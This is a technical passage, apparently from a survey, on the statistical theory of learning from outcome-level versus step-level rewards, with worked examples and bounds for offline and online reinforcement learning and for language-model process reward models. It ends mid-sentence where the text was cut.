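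The second idea is to account for the change of policy one step at a time. At each step, the new policy encounters these bad states, or bad moves between states, at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the data policy does. Adding this up over $H$ steps limits the chance that the new policy encounters any of them. On an attempt that avoids them all, each step's error roughly equals the change in the stable sum from one state to the next. These changes cancel along the attempt, leaving only a small discrepancy per step. The argument doesn't involve comparing the probabilities of complete trajectories, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ doesn't appear. One factor of $H$ comes from adding up the probabilities, and the other two come from squaring the accumulated discrepancy.

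Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, prove a sharper version with a shorter proof. It bounds the squared average error instead of the average squared error, which is all that Theorem 1 needs:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)]\big)^2\;\le\;H\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

This reduces the horizon factor in Theorem 1 from $H^{3/2}$ to $H^{1/2}$. The table compares the bounds for a task with one state and two actions per step, using data collected by choosing actions at random. Each entry is the factor by which the squared error can grow when the learner switches to a policy that always makes the same choices.

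| Steps | Trajectory coverage | Jia and colleagues, without the constant | Yuan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 250 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 16,000 | 40 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 250,000 | 100 |

The original proof has a constant of 7,425, so its bound beats trajectory coverage in this task only at 29 steps or more. The sharper bound is already better at five steps.

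Some dependence on $H$ is unavoidable. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the fitted reward is 0.01 too high for one action and 0.01 too low for the other. In data where actions are chosen at random, these errors mostly cancel, and a typical total is off by about 0.1. If a policy always takes the overrated action, its total is off by 1, so its squared error is about 100 times as large.

The theorem guarantees accurate values for policies, not accurate scores for steps. In the travel example, the learner ranks all four routes correctly while overrating both first legs. Its fitted rewards are good enough for choosing a policy, but they wouldn't be a reliable way to tell a traveller which leg was disappointing. (If the learner can run new rollouts, the same paper proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward.)

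### When the state is the whole text

If the state after the first leg records how the traveller arrived, flying after a bus ride and flying after a train ride are different state-action pairs with separate rewards. The three ratings contain no information about the reward for flying after a bus ride, so the fitted total for bus and plane could be anything.

Suppose the data policy takes the bus 10 per cent of the time and, independently, the plane 10 per cent of the time, so that 1 per cent of trips combine the two. For a policy that always takes the bus and the plane, $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 100. If all routes share one middle state, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 10. If the state records the first leg, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is also 100, so state-action coverage no longer has an advantage.

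Text generation is like the second case. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so the last state and the last token together make up the whole trajectory, and the two kinds of coverage are the same. If a new policy makes every token of a 500-token response just 1 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. Theorem 1 still holds, but the amount of data it requires may be impractical.

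Jia and colleagues make the same point about *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They write that state-action coverage "essentially reduces to" trajectory coverage when each token counts as an action. They suggest that their bounds are more useful in areas such as robotics, where a state can summarise the situation without containing the whole history.

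This objection means that the theorem gives little reason to think the two kinds of supervision are equally good for language models, because two very loose bounds can agree while the actual data requirements differ. It doesn't show that step rewards are better for text, since the standard guarantees for learners with step rewards also depend on $C_{\text{sa}}$ and so weaken too.

One reply is that a reward model generalises across histories instead of learning a separate reward for each one. If it has to give similar scores in similar situations, ratings of train and plane trips also give some information about flying after a bus ride. $C_{\text{sa}}$ ignores this generalisation. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point to alternative measures of coverage that consider only functions in the learner's class, although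 their own theorems use $C_{\text{sa}}$. How much this generalisation helps depends on the reward model.

Yuan and colleagues used their lemma to analyse TBRM, which trains language models on final scores alone. It treats the model's raw token scores as Q-values and, for each attempt, squares a single measure of how inconsistent they are with the final score. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math and four attempts per question, TBRM averaged 45.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1 per cent for GRPO. The experiment didn't test the guarantee for data from a very different policy, because the model learned from attempts it had just generated, which kept the data policy and the new policy close.

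### Additive rewards and the candidate set

Theorem 1 also assumes the total is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the bus usually arrives too late for the plane, so the route is worth only 0.1. No separate scores for the legs can reproduce this, and the prediction of 0.6 is wrong. The designer can make the rewards additive again by recording the first leg in the state, but this worsens coverage.

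Any score can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state contains the whole history and the last step receives the entire score. A language model with an answer checker fits this description, so filling in the step rewards adds nothing to its data. The theorem compares a total only with the step rewards that add up to it. A human judgement that the third line of a proof is unsound is not one of those rewards, so the theorem doesn't imply that such judgements are redundant.

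$\mathcal{R}$ must contain the true reward function, which is more likely if the set is large, but the amount of data needed grows with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$. If each digit in the puzzle is either right or wrong and the state is the position, there are 40 state-action pairs and at most $2^{40}$ candidates, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most about 28. If the state is everything entered so far, there are 11,110 pairs and $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ can reach about 7,700. Using the full history as the state therefore makes the problem harder by increasing both the number of pairs and $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, unless the designer knows enough about the rewards to rule out most candidates.

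### Preferences and DPO

Jia and colleagues extend their result to comparisons between attempts using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{e^{r(\tau)}+e^{r(\tau')}}$$

The learner chooses the reward function that makes the observed preferences most likely. The bound has the same form as Theorem 1, multiplied by $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. This factor is about 7 when $V_{\max}$ is 1 and about 110,000 when it is 5. It grows this quickly because comparisons give little information about the size of a large difference. An attempt whose total is higher by 5 is preferred 99.3 per cent of the time, and one whose total is higher by 6 is preferred 99.8 per cent of the time.

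DPO skips the separate reward model. It trains a policy $\pi$ directly and treats

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

as the total score of an attempt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages departures from it. This logarithm is a sum over steps, so the lemma applies, and the bound depends on $C_{\text{sa}}$ instead of $C_{\text{traj}}$. The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the set of policies contains the best one under this penalty, and that the log-ratio of $\pi(\tau)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ never exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$ in size.

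The last assumption matters for text because it limits $C_{\text{traj}}$ to $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, regardless of the response's length. With $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000. With $\beta = 0.01$, it is about 10⁴³. A strong penalty can keep trajectory coverage finite and perhaps manageable, but it also keeps the new policy close to the old one.

### The cost of noisy totals

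In their conference abstract, Jia and colleagues describe outcome supervision as "no more statistically difficult" than process supervision. The preprint abstract adds "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Ren and Xie investigate how large these factors have to be.

The total can be noisy, as long as it is right on average, and each step earns between 0 and 1, so totals can reach $H$. The algorithm, OPAC, is pessimistic and repeats two stages. It first looks for step rewards and values that fit the data but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions that have high values under this unfavourable estimate. If the candidate sets contain suitable functions, OPAC needs about $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\text{sa}}$ concerns only the best policy.

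Ren and Xie also prove that some tasks require order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Their example is a chain of $H$ steps with two actions each, one slightly better than the other. The label for a trajectory is either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that make its average equal the true total. An earlier lower bound for data with step rewards is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they conclude that seeing only totals adds a factor of $H$ to the number of trajectories needed.

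That comparison involves two different tasks. In the chain, a learner that saw a noisy reward of 0 or 1 after every step would need order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, so the gap there is a factor of $H^2$, or 400 for 20 steps. If the totals were exact, $H+1$ suitably different trajectories would determine the value of every policy, so much of the need for data comes from noise in the label. The upper and lower bounds are also further apart than the notation suggests, because the upper bound hides the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, and in this chain that logarithm is proportional to $H$.

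OPAC also works with preferences, and its bound still depends on $H^2$ and on coverage of the best policy. However, the bound also includes a constant that grows exponentially with $\gamma H$, where $\gamma$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in the total. With $\gamma = 1$ and 20 steps, this constant multiplies the number of comparisons by about a billion.

All these results concern fixed datasets. Ren and Xie cite a proof that the gap can be exponential when a learner collects its own data.

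### Scores that are not sums

The original four-step puzzle gives a reward of 1 only if every digit is right. Ren and Xie call this an *all-success* objective and prove that learning it from outcomes can take exponentially many trajectories. In their example, the learner must find a hidden string of $H$ bits from a dataset of random guesses, each labelled 1 if the whole string is right and 0 otherwise. State-action coverage is excellent, with $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$, but nearly every label is 0. In the worst case, any learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ guesses to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8, or about 262,000 guesses for 20 bits. One guess would again be enough if each bit were marked separately, and 21 suitably different guesses would be enough if each label gave the exact number of correct bits.

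This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the all-success score isn't a sum of rewards for individual bits. It becomes a sum if the state includes all earlier bits and the whole reward is given at the last step, but $C_{\text{sa}}$ then rises from 2 to $2^H$, so the exponential dependence on $H$ moves from the objective to the coverage.

Ren and Xie then look for objectives between these extremes. They consider scores that one can calculate backwards from the last step, with

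$$R_h = a_h(r_h)\,R_{h+1} + b_h(r_h)$$

where $R_h$ is the score from step $h$ onwards and $a_h$ lies between 0 and 1. A plain sum has $a_h = 1$ and $b_h = r_h$, while an all-success score has $a_h = r_h$ and $b_h = 0$. Two coefficients then describe how much information about the step rewards gets lost.

The *reward process coefficient* $\kappa$ concerns the data. It compares two candidate reward functions $r$ and $r'$ and takes the worst case:

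$$\kappa = \sup_{r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}$$

Here $R(\tau;r)$ is the score of the whole attempt under $r$, and the averages are over the data. A large $\kappa$ means that very different step rewards can produce almost the same total scores. In the hidden-string problem, $\kappa$ is at least $H\,2^{H-1}$, which is more than ten million for 20 bits.

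The *Bellman inverse coefficient* $\chi$ concerns the planning that follows. Offline algorithms estimate an action's value from its reward and the next state's estimated value. $\chi$ has the same numerator as $\kappa$, but its denominator measures how much these estimates differ under the two reward functions. For plain sums, $\chi$ is 1. For an all-success score, any difference in a step's reward is multiplied by the probability of getting all the remaining steps right. If that probability is always at least $v$, then $\chi$ is at most $1/v^2$, which is 4 for $v = 0.5$ and a million for $v = 0.001$.

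Under their assumptions, a generalised version of OPAC falls short of the best policy by at most order

$$V_{\max}^2\,L\left(H\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,C_{\text{sa}}}{n}}+H^2\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{n}}\right)$$

plus smaller terms, where $L$ limits how quickly $a_h$ and $b_h$ can change with the reward. If $\kappa$ and $\chi$ grow only polynomially with the horizon, so does the amount of data needed.

| Score for the attempt | Does the theorem apply? | Source of difficulty |
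| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of step rewards | yes | polynomial horizon factors |
| 1 if every step succeeds | yes | $\kappa$ and $\chi$ can be exponential |
| Exponential of a multiple of the sum | only if no step can increase the score | can also need exponentially many attempts |
| Sum up to the first reward of zero or less | no, because $a_h$ jumps | the score can hide where the attempt failed |
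| Largest step reward | no, because the recursion has a different form | one high reward hides all the others |

In the fourth row, an attempt that earns 1, 1 and then −1 scores 1 in total, and so does one that earns 0.1 on each of ten steps. Step rewards would immediately show that the first attempt failed at its third step.

A task can have a large $\kappa$ without being hard. In the travel example, moving 0.2 from the second leg to the first changes the step rewards but none of the totals. If the learner considers both versions possible, $\kappa$ is infinite, but the learner can still find the best route. Ren and Xie avoid this problem for plain sums by using the change-of-measure lemma instead of $\kappa$. They acknowledge that their conditions don't fully identify which objectives are learnable, and they assume that the learner knows the rule for combining the step rewards.

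The all-success result is the closest of these to mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. But its lower bound depends on the data being almost all failures. In the hidden-string problem, a single success reveals the whole string, so the number of attempts needed is roughly one divided by the data policy's success rate. With a 20-bit string, that is about a million attempts for random guessing, but only about eight for a policy that gets each bit right nine times in ten.

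## When only step-level feedback makes learning feasible

A learner that gathers its own data can change what it tries as results come in, rather than relying on a fixed set of random guesses. But a total score gives it less guidance in choosing its attempts than separate scores for the steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this disadvantage is small in some environments and exponentially large in others. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, makes a different argument for step-level feedback, which is that the effect of an early step can fade until it is almost undetectable in the final result.

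### Coverability and the cost of exploring with totals

Coverage compares a dataset with the policies a learner might choose. A learner that explores has no dataset at the start, so the theory asks how good the coverage of the best possible dataset would be. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the *coverability* of the environment:

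$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\;\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu_h$ can be any distribution over states and actions at step $h$, and $\pi$ ranges over the policies the learner may use. To calculate coverability, one can take the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state-action pair, add these probabilities up at each step, and take the largest sum. If the state in the four-step puzzle is just the position, there are ten pairs at each step, and each has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 10. If the state includes the digits entered so far, there are 10,000 pairs at the last step and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 10,000. Coverability can be small even when there are many states. A robot's camera may produce millions of different images, but if the robot's position determines what happens next, coverability grows with the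 number of positions, not images.

The definition has to consider all policies. Some offline algorithms only need data that cover the best policy, but the best policy's own attempts provide such data in every environment. The fact that these data exist therefore doesn't make exploration easier.

Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that sees only totals can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one after a number of attempts of order

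$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to further logarithmic factors, where $N$ measures the size of the sets of candidate functions. Totals lie between 0 and 1. The sets must contain the true reward function and the values of the best policy, and they must satisfy a condition called *completeness*: if the learner updates a candidate value function by one step using any candidate reward, the result must also be in the set. The corresponding bound for learners with step rewards, from Xie and colleagues, is smaller by a factor of about $H$. When coverability is low, totals are therefore nearly as good as step rewards for exploration too.

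The algorithm repeats two stages:

1. It scores every combination of a candidate value function and a candidate reward function. The score rises with the value predicted for the start, and falls if the values and rewards are inconsistent with each other or the rewards don't add up to the observed totals. It picks the combination with the highest score.
2. It runs $H$ attempts. In the first, it follows the policy that these values recommend for one step and then switches to a fixed reference policy. In the second, it switches after two steps, and so on. Comparing the totals shows how much each further step under the new policy contributed.

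### Why fitting the reward first can fail

With a fixed dataset, a learner can fit the step rewards and then plan with them. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that does this while exploring may never find the best policy. Their example has two steps with two actions each, and only the second choice matters.

| | True rewards | Wrong candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step, either action | 0.20 | 0.00 |
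| Second step, action A | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Second step, action B | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Total with A | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total with B | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Suppose the learner has only tried B. Both candidates predict its total perfectly, so the fitting procedure may return the wrong one. If it does, B appears to be the better action, so the learner takes B again, sees 0.39 again, and learns nothing new. It loses 0.01 on every attempt from then on. Optimism doesn't help, because the learner is optimistic only about values and treats the fitted rewards as known.

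When the learner chooses rewards and values together, the true rewards remain among the candidates, with a predicted total of 0.40. Because the learner is optimistic, it then tries A, and the result rules out the wrong candidate. A learner that tried A even once at random would also recover. The example therefore shows the danger of acting on a fitted reward model without exploring, but it isn't evidence against reward models in general.

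If transitions are deterministic, a separate reward model is unnecessary. The reward for a step is then its Q-value minus the value of the next state, so a candidate value function can predict an attempt's total reward. The simpler algorithm without a reward model no longer needs completeness and runs one attempt per round, but its bound contains $H^4$ instead of $H^3$. The learner can also use comparisons between attempts instead of total rewards, with the same kind of exponential constant as for fixed datasets.

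Text generation has deterministic transitions, but when the state is the whole text, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses. It is at most $K$ if the learner stays close enough to its starting model that no allowed policy makes any response more than $K$ times as likely as the starting model does, because responses sampled from the starting model provide that coverage.

### A two-step problem with an exponential gap

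The exponential gap that Ren and Xie cite for learners that collect their own data comes from a problem with only two steps. The learner must find a hidden direction $v$, one of $N$ known unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Any two of these vectors have an inner product of at most 2/3, and $N$ can grow as fast as $1.5^{d/2}$.

The learner first picks a vector $a$ and moves to a state labelled $a$. It knows this rule in advance. Its second action has no effect. The two average rewards are

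$$r_1=\tfrac13\Big(1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max\big(\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23,\,0\big)\Big),\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big(1-\langle a,v\rangle\big)$$

where $\langle a,v\rangle$ is the inner product, which is larger the closer $a$ is to $v$. Each reward is a *generalised linear* function, meaning a fixed function of one inner product.

The second reward falls as $a$ approaches $v$, so a learner that sees it can tell whether each guess is better than the last. Without noise, $d$ suitable guesses would give enough linear equations to calculate $v$. With noise, existing algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. But when the two rewards are added, the rising and falling parts cancel:

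$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max\big(\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23,\,0\big)$$

The total is 7/9 for the right vector and exactly 2/3 for every other one. A near miss scores the same as a guess in the opposite direction, so the learner can only test the candidates one by one. Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$. With 100 dimensions, there can be about 640 million candidates, while $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is one million at an accuracy of 0.1. With 200 dimensions, there can be about $4\times10^{17}$ candidates, compared with four million. Exact totals would remove the gap in Ren and Xie's chain of steps with additive rewards, but not here, because all the wrong answers have the same total.

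This is consistent with the positive result because coverability is at least $N$ here. Each candidate vector is a separate first action, and some policy takes it with certainty. The bound of order $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore exponential in $d$ too, and it would be just as large for a learner that had step rewards but relied only on coverability. A learner with step rewards does better by using the shape of the reward function, which the sum of the rewards does not preserve, to learn something about all the other candidates from one guess.

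The exact cancellation is artificial. If the second reward cancelled only 90 per cent of the slope, the total would still rise slightly towards $v$, and the learner would need roughly a hundred times as many attempts as with the full slope, rather than exponentially many. But an all-or-nothing score can be just as flat without any cancellation. In the four-step puzzle, for example, nearly every attempt scores 0.

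For a language model, the difficulty then depends on how often its starting version already succeeds. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse linear models that write a response one token at a time. If the starting model gives the right response with probability $\alpha$, a version of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with order

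$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

checks of the final answer, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly right tokens differ from wrong ones. On questions the starting model practically never gets right, outcome rewards may require a number of checks exponential in the length of the response, however developers trained the starting model. With a process reward model, the bound depends on the probabilities of individual tokens instead. This helps because a model can have a fair chance of getting the next token right even when it almost never gets the whole response right.

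### How the trace of an early step fades

Emadi asks how many final results are needed to tell whether a particular step tended to be good or bad. The question applies to factories as well as to reasoning, since a semiconductor wafer may pass through 50 stages before its only test. Suppose an attempt is either on track or off track, and each later step switches it with probability 0.05. An attempt that is on track now is more likely to be on track at the end than one that is off track now, but the difference in probability is multiplied by 0.9 with each step. It is 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 50.

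To make this general, Emadi measures the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by their *χ²-divergence*, the sum of $(p-q)^2/q$ over all possible outcomes. Telling the distributions apart takes about one sample divided by the divergence. The *contraction coefficient* $\eta$ is the largest share of the divergence that can survive a step. In the on-track example it is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the divergence just after the step in question is $\Delta^2$, and $k$ steps remain, the divergence between the final results is at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$. Leaving out a factor for the permitted error, the number of results $n$ must then satisfy

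$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\eta^{k}\Delta^2}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the *critical horizon*, the furthest distance from the end at which final results can still identify a bad step:

$$k\;\le\;\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With 10,000 results and a signal $\Delta^2$ of 0.2, the numerator is $\ln 2{,}000$, or about 7.6. Dividing by $\ln(1/0.85) = 0.163$ gives 47 steps, and dividing by $\ln(1/0.90) = 0.105$ gives 72.

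| Contraction $\eta$ | Horizon with 10,000 results | Horizon with 1,000,000 results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 47 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 72 | 116 |
| 0.99 | 756 | 1,214 |

A hundred times as much data extends the horizon by only 60 per cent, but a small change in $\eta$ changes it a lot. For the 50-stage wafer line, Emadi concludes that final tests are insufficient at $\eta = 0.85$ and sufficient at $\eta = 0.90$. The formula supports only the first conclusion, because it gives an upper bound on how far a signal can reach, and the actual signal may fade sooner. In Emadi's simulation with $\eta = 0.7$, a simple classifier did no better than guessing at about 23 steps, while the formula gave 26.

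A step beyond the horizon also has little effect on the result. If the divergence between two success rates is $1/n$, the rates differ by at most $0.5/\sqrt n$, or half a percentage point for 10,000 results. A developer who cares only about final answers loses at most that much by misjudging one such step. But many small losses can add up, and a developer who needs every line of a proof to be sound can't ignore them. The loss also depends on the policy that completes the attempt, so a step that hardly matters now may matter once the policy improves.

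### Parallel attempts and checkpoints

GRPO runs several attempts at each question, which gives the learner more results. Emadi argues that this helps only a little. If the results of $W$ attempts from the same starting point have correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$W_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. A fivefold increase in data extends the 47-step horizon to 57 steps.

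On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts at the same problem, so 16 attempts gave about as much information as two independent ones. But when a model samples attempts independently from a fixed prompt, they are uncorrelated. The measured correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others, so all the attempts at them tend to succeed. In that case, more attempts keep improving the estimate for a given problem, and the cap applies only to averages across problems. The logarithm in the horizon formula is a firmer limit, since even a hundred independent attempts per question would extend the horizon only from 47 to 75 steps.

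Checking the work partway through is much more effective, because the signal from a step only has to last until the next checkpoint. If every step has the same contraction, evenly spaced checkpoints are best because they minimize the longest unchecked stretch, which is $H/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up, for $m$ checkpoints. On the wafer line with $\eta = 0.85$, one checkpoint at stage 25 lowers the minimum number of wafers from about 16,900 to 290. In Emadi's example, a final test costs \$10 and an intermediate inspection costs \$50, so the minimum cost falls from about \$169,000 to \$17,400, even though each wafer costs six times as much to test.

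When contraction varies, one should measure distance as the sum of $\ln(1/\eta)$ over the steps and place each checkpoint as late as the number of samples allows. In Emadi's example, a customer deals with a company 50 times, and the signal fades quickly over roughly the first ten contacts ($\eta = 0.6$) and slowly afterwards ($\eta = 0.95$). With 1,000 customers and a signal of 0.3, the rule places a single checkpoint after contact 16, leaving the last 34 contacts unchecked. For the amount of data to grow only polynomially with the number of steps $H$, the number of checkpoints must grow as $H/\log H$, which is almost in proportion to $H$.

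### Whether the signal fades in language models

All these results assume that $\eta$ is below 1, which fails if the state is the full text. Two attempts that differ in their third line still differ there at the end, so the difference is never lost and the formula sets no limit. Emadi therefore defines the state as the meaning of the text, so that "therefore x = 5" and "thus x equals 5" count as the same state. Attempts with different meanings can then reach the same meaning later, and the difference between them fades. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, can speed this up.

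But the state must also contain everything that influences what the model writes next. If the model calculates a value in line 3 and uses it in line 80, the state must include that value at every line in between, and attempts with different values may never converge. Adding enough detail to the state always satisfies this requirement, but it can push $\eta$ back towards 1. Emadi does not measure a contraction rate for a language model. The exact agreement with the decay formula comes from artificial ten-state chains that Emadi built to have a chosen $\eta$, and the experiments on GSM8K tested other parts of the theory.

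If errors are permanent, so that one wrong step ruins the attempt, the contraction coefficient $\eta$ equals the probability $p$ that each step is right. At 99 per cent accuracy, the horizon with 10,000 results and a signal of 0.2 is 756 steps, so fading would rarely be an obstacle. At 85 per cent, a 50-step attempt would succeed about three times in 10,000. In such tasks, as in the hidden-string problem, the signal is weak because the learner almost never sees a success.

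The lower bound also covers only tests that use final results alone, although a learner can usually read the intermediate steps. In the on-track example, a learner that recognises the two states could observe that attempts switch between them 5 per cent of the time, and that those on track at the end succeed. It could then work backwards to conclude that being on track is better even 50 steps from the end, without waiting for tens of thousands of results. Emadi points to reports that value networks trained on outcomes give nearly the same prediction for every early step, and argues that this is the best they can do with the information available. That follows only if the networks can't recognise equivalent situations in different texts and chain their estimates together. How well language models can do this is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

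### Counting correct steps and requiring all of them

Once a learner has step labels, it needs a way to combine them. It can maximise the expected number of correct steps, or the probability that every step is correct. If steps are independent and each is right with probability $p$, these are

$$J_{\text{add}}=Hp,\qquad J_{\text{mult}}=p^H$$

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 100-step attempt has 99 correct steps on average, but only $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, of attempts have no errors.

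In this formula, raising $p$ improves both objectives, so they don't conflict. They can conflict when errors can be spread across attempts or concentrated in some of them. Suppose one policy makes one mistake in every 100-step attempt, while another makes none in half its attempts and ten in the rest. The first averages 99 correct steps but never succeeds, while the second averages 95 and succeeds half the time. Maximizing the sum of step scores therefore selects the first policy.

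The all-steps objective, $J_{\text{mult}}$, is harder to optimise when per-step accuracy $p$ starts low. As $p$ increases, the sum $J_{\text{add}}$ rises at a rate of $H$, while $J_{\text{mult}}$ rises at a rate of $Hp^{H-1}$. Even with $p = 0.95$, the second rate is only about 0.6 per cent of the first over 100 steps. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to the all-steps objective as accuracy improves, but doesn't test whether this trains better models.

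Emadi looked for the conflict in 50 solutions to GSM8K problems and found eight with wrong answers in which at least 80 per cent of the steps passed an automatic check. In six of these, every step passed, so multiplying the step scores would also have given full marks. Those six show a weakness in the checker, which tested whether the calculations were numerically consistent and missed errors in setting up the problem. At most two of the 50 solutions therefore show the difference between adding and multiplying.

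### Restarting from an intermediate step

A program can save the first 20 steps of a language model's attempt and restart from there any number of times, whereas a wafer can't be returned to stage 20 of manufacturing. Restarts make automatic step labels possible. They also let the learner concentrate its attempts on one decision and remove the variation that earlier steps would add.

Restarts don't stop the signal from fading. Emadi credits the success of VinePPO, a training method that uses restarts, to a shorter effective depth, but an attempt that restarts at step 20 of 100 still has to complete 80 steps before it gets a result. In the on-track example, comparing two states 50 steps from the end takes tens of thousands of continuations, whether or not the learner can restart. Restarts also don't help in the two-step problem of Chen and colleagues if the score still covers the whole attempt,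 because the total remains 2/3 for every wrong first choice. If the score covered only what followed the restart, it would be the second step's reward, so the learner would have step-level feedback.

Restarts are most useful when errors are permanent and the learner already has one correct attempt. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, but if it restarts 80 steps into a correct attempt, it completes the last 20 steps 12 per cent of the time. It can practise those steps first, with frequent successes to learn from, and then restart from earlier and earlier points as it improves. This method uses only final scores, but it needs a correct attempt to begin with, such as a worked solution or a lucky success.

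## What a step's score should measure

A developer who can restart a model from a saved step can score that step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A person marking the same solution would instead judge whether the step itself is correct. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these value-based and correctness-based labels, and note that a logically correct step need not make success more likely. A score can also measure progress, which is how much the step changed the chance of success.

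### Correctness, value and progress

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem. It restates the question, makes an arithmetic error, and then corrects it.

| Step | Correctness | Value (Q-value) | Progress (advantage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restates the question | correct | 0.5 | 0 |
| Makes a slip | wrong | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Corrects the slip | unclear | 0.6 | +0.4 |

The restatement is correct but useless. A correctness label gives it the same credit as a real insight, unless the labeler can mark it neutral. Its Q-value of 0.5 reflects the position the model was already in. Only the advantage, which measures the change from that position, gives it no credit.

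If the model nearly always catches its own mistakes, a mistake may lower its chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.48, which gives that step an advantage of just −0.02.

A step that repairs an earlier error is hard to label because "correct" is ambiguous after an error. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, points out that a deduction from a false premise can make sense and still be on the wrong path. It therefore asks only for the first error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines its labels in the same way. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, annotators stopped at the first error, so a PRM that learns from it is trained on few examples of repairs.

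Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, define correctness differently. A partial solution is valid if it contains no *unresolved* error. For each step, their PRM predicts a probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability $p_t$ that the solution is valid is then

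$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If $p$ is 0.95 before the slip, and the slip has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, then $p$ falls to about 0.10. A correction with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.8$ raises it to about 0.81. Fixing the repair probability $\beta$ at zero lowered accuracy in a search for good solutions from 72.2 to 68.9 per cent. The ProcessBench score fell only from 65.8 to 64.5, which makes sense because the task is to find the first error, and this doesn't test repairs.

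### Adding up scores along an attempt

A reinforcement learner maximises the sum of its rewards. A step score is therefore safe to use as a reward only if the policy with the highest sum is also the best policy by the true reward. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages have this property, whichever policy $\mu$ supplies them. The proof rests on the *performance difference lemma*, a result from 2002:

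$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true return, and the average on the right is over attempts by $\pi$. The lemma holds because an advantage is, on average, the step's reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. These changes cancel over an attempt, except for the value at the start, which is $J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximising the summed advantages also maximises the true return, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy.

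In practice, a developer has to estimate the advantages. Suppose the estimates have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on some distribution of states and actions, and training finds a policy within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best one under those estimates. The policy then falls short of the true best by at most

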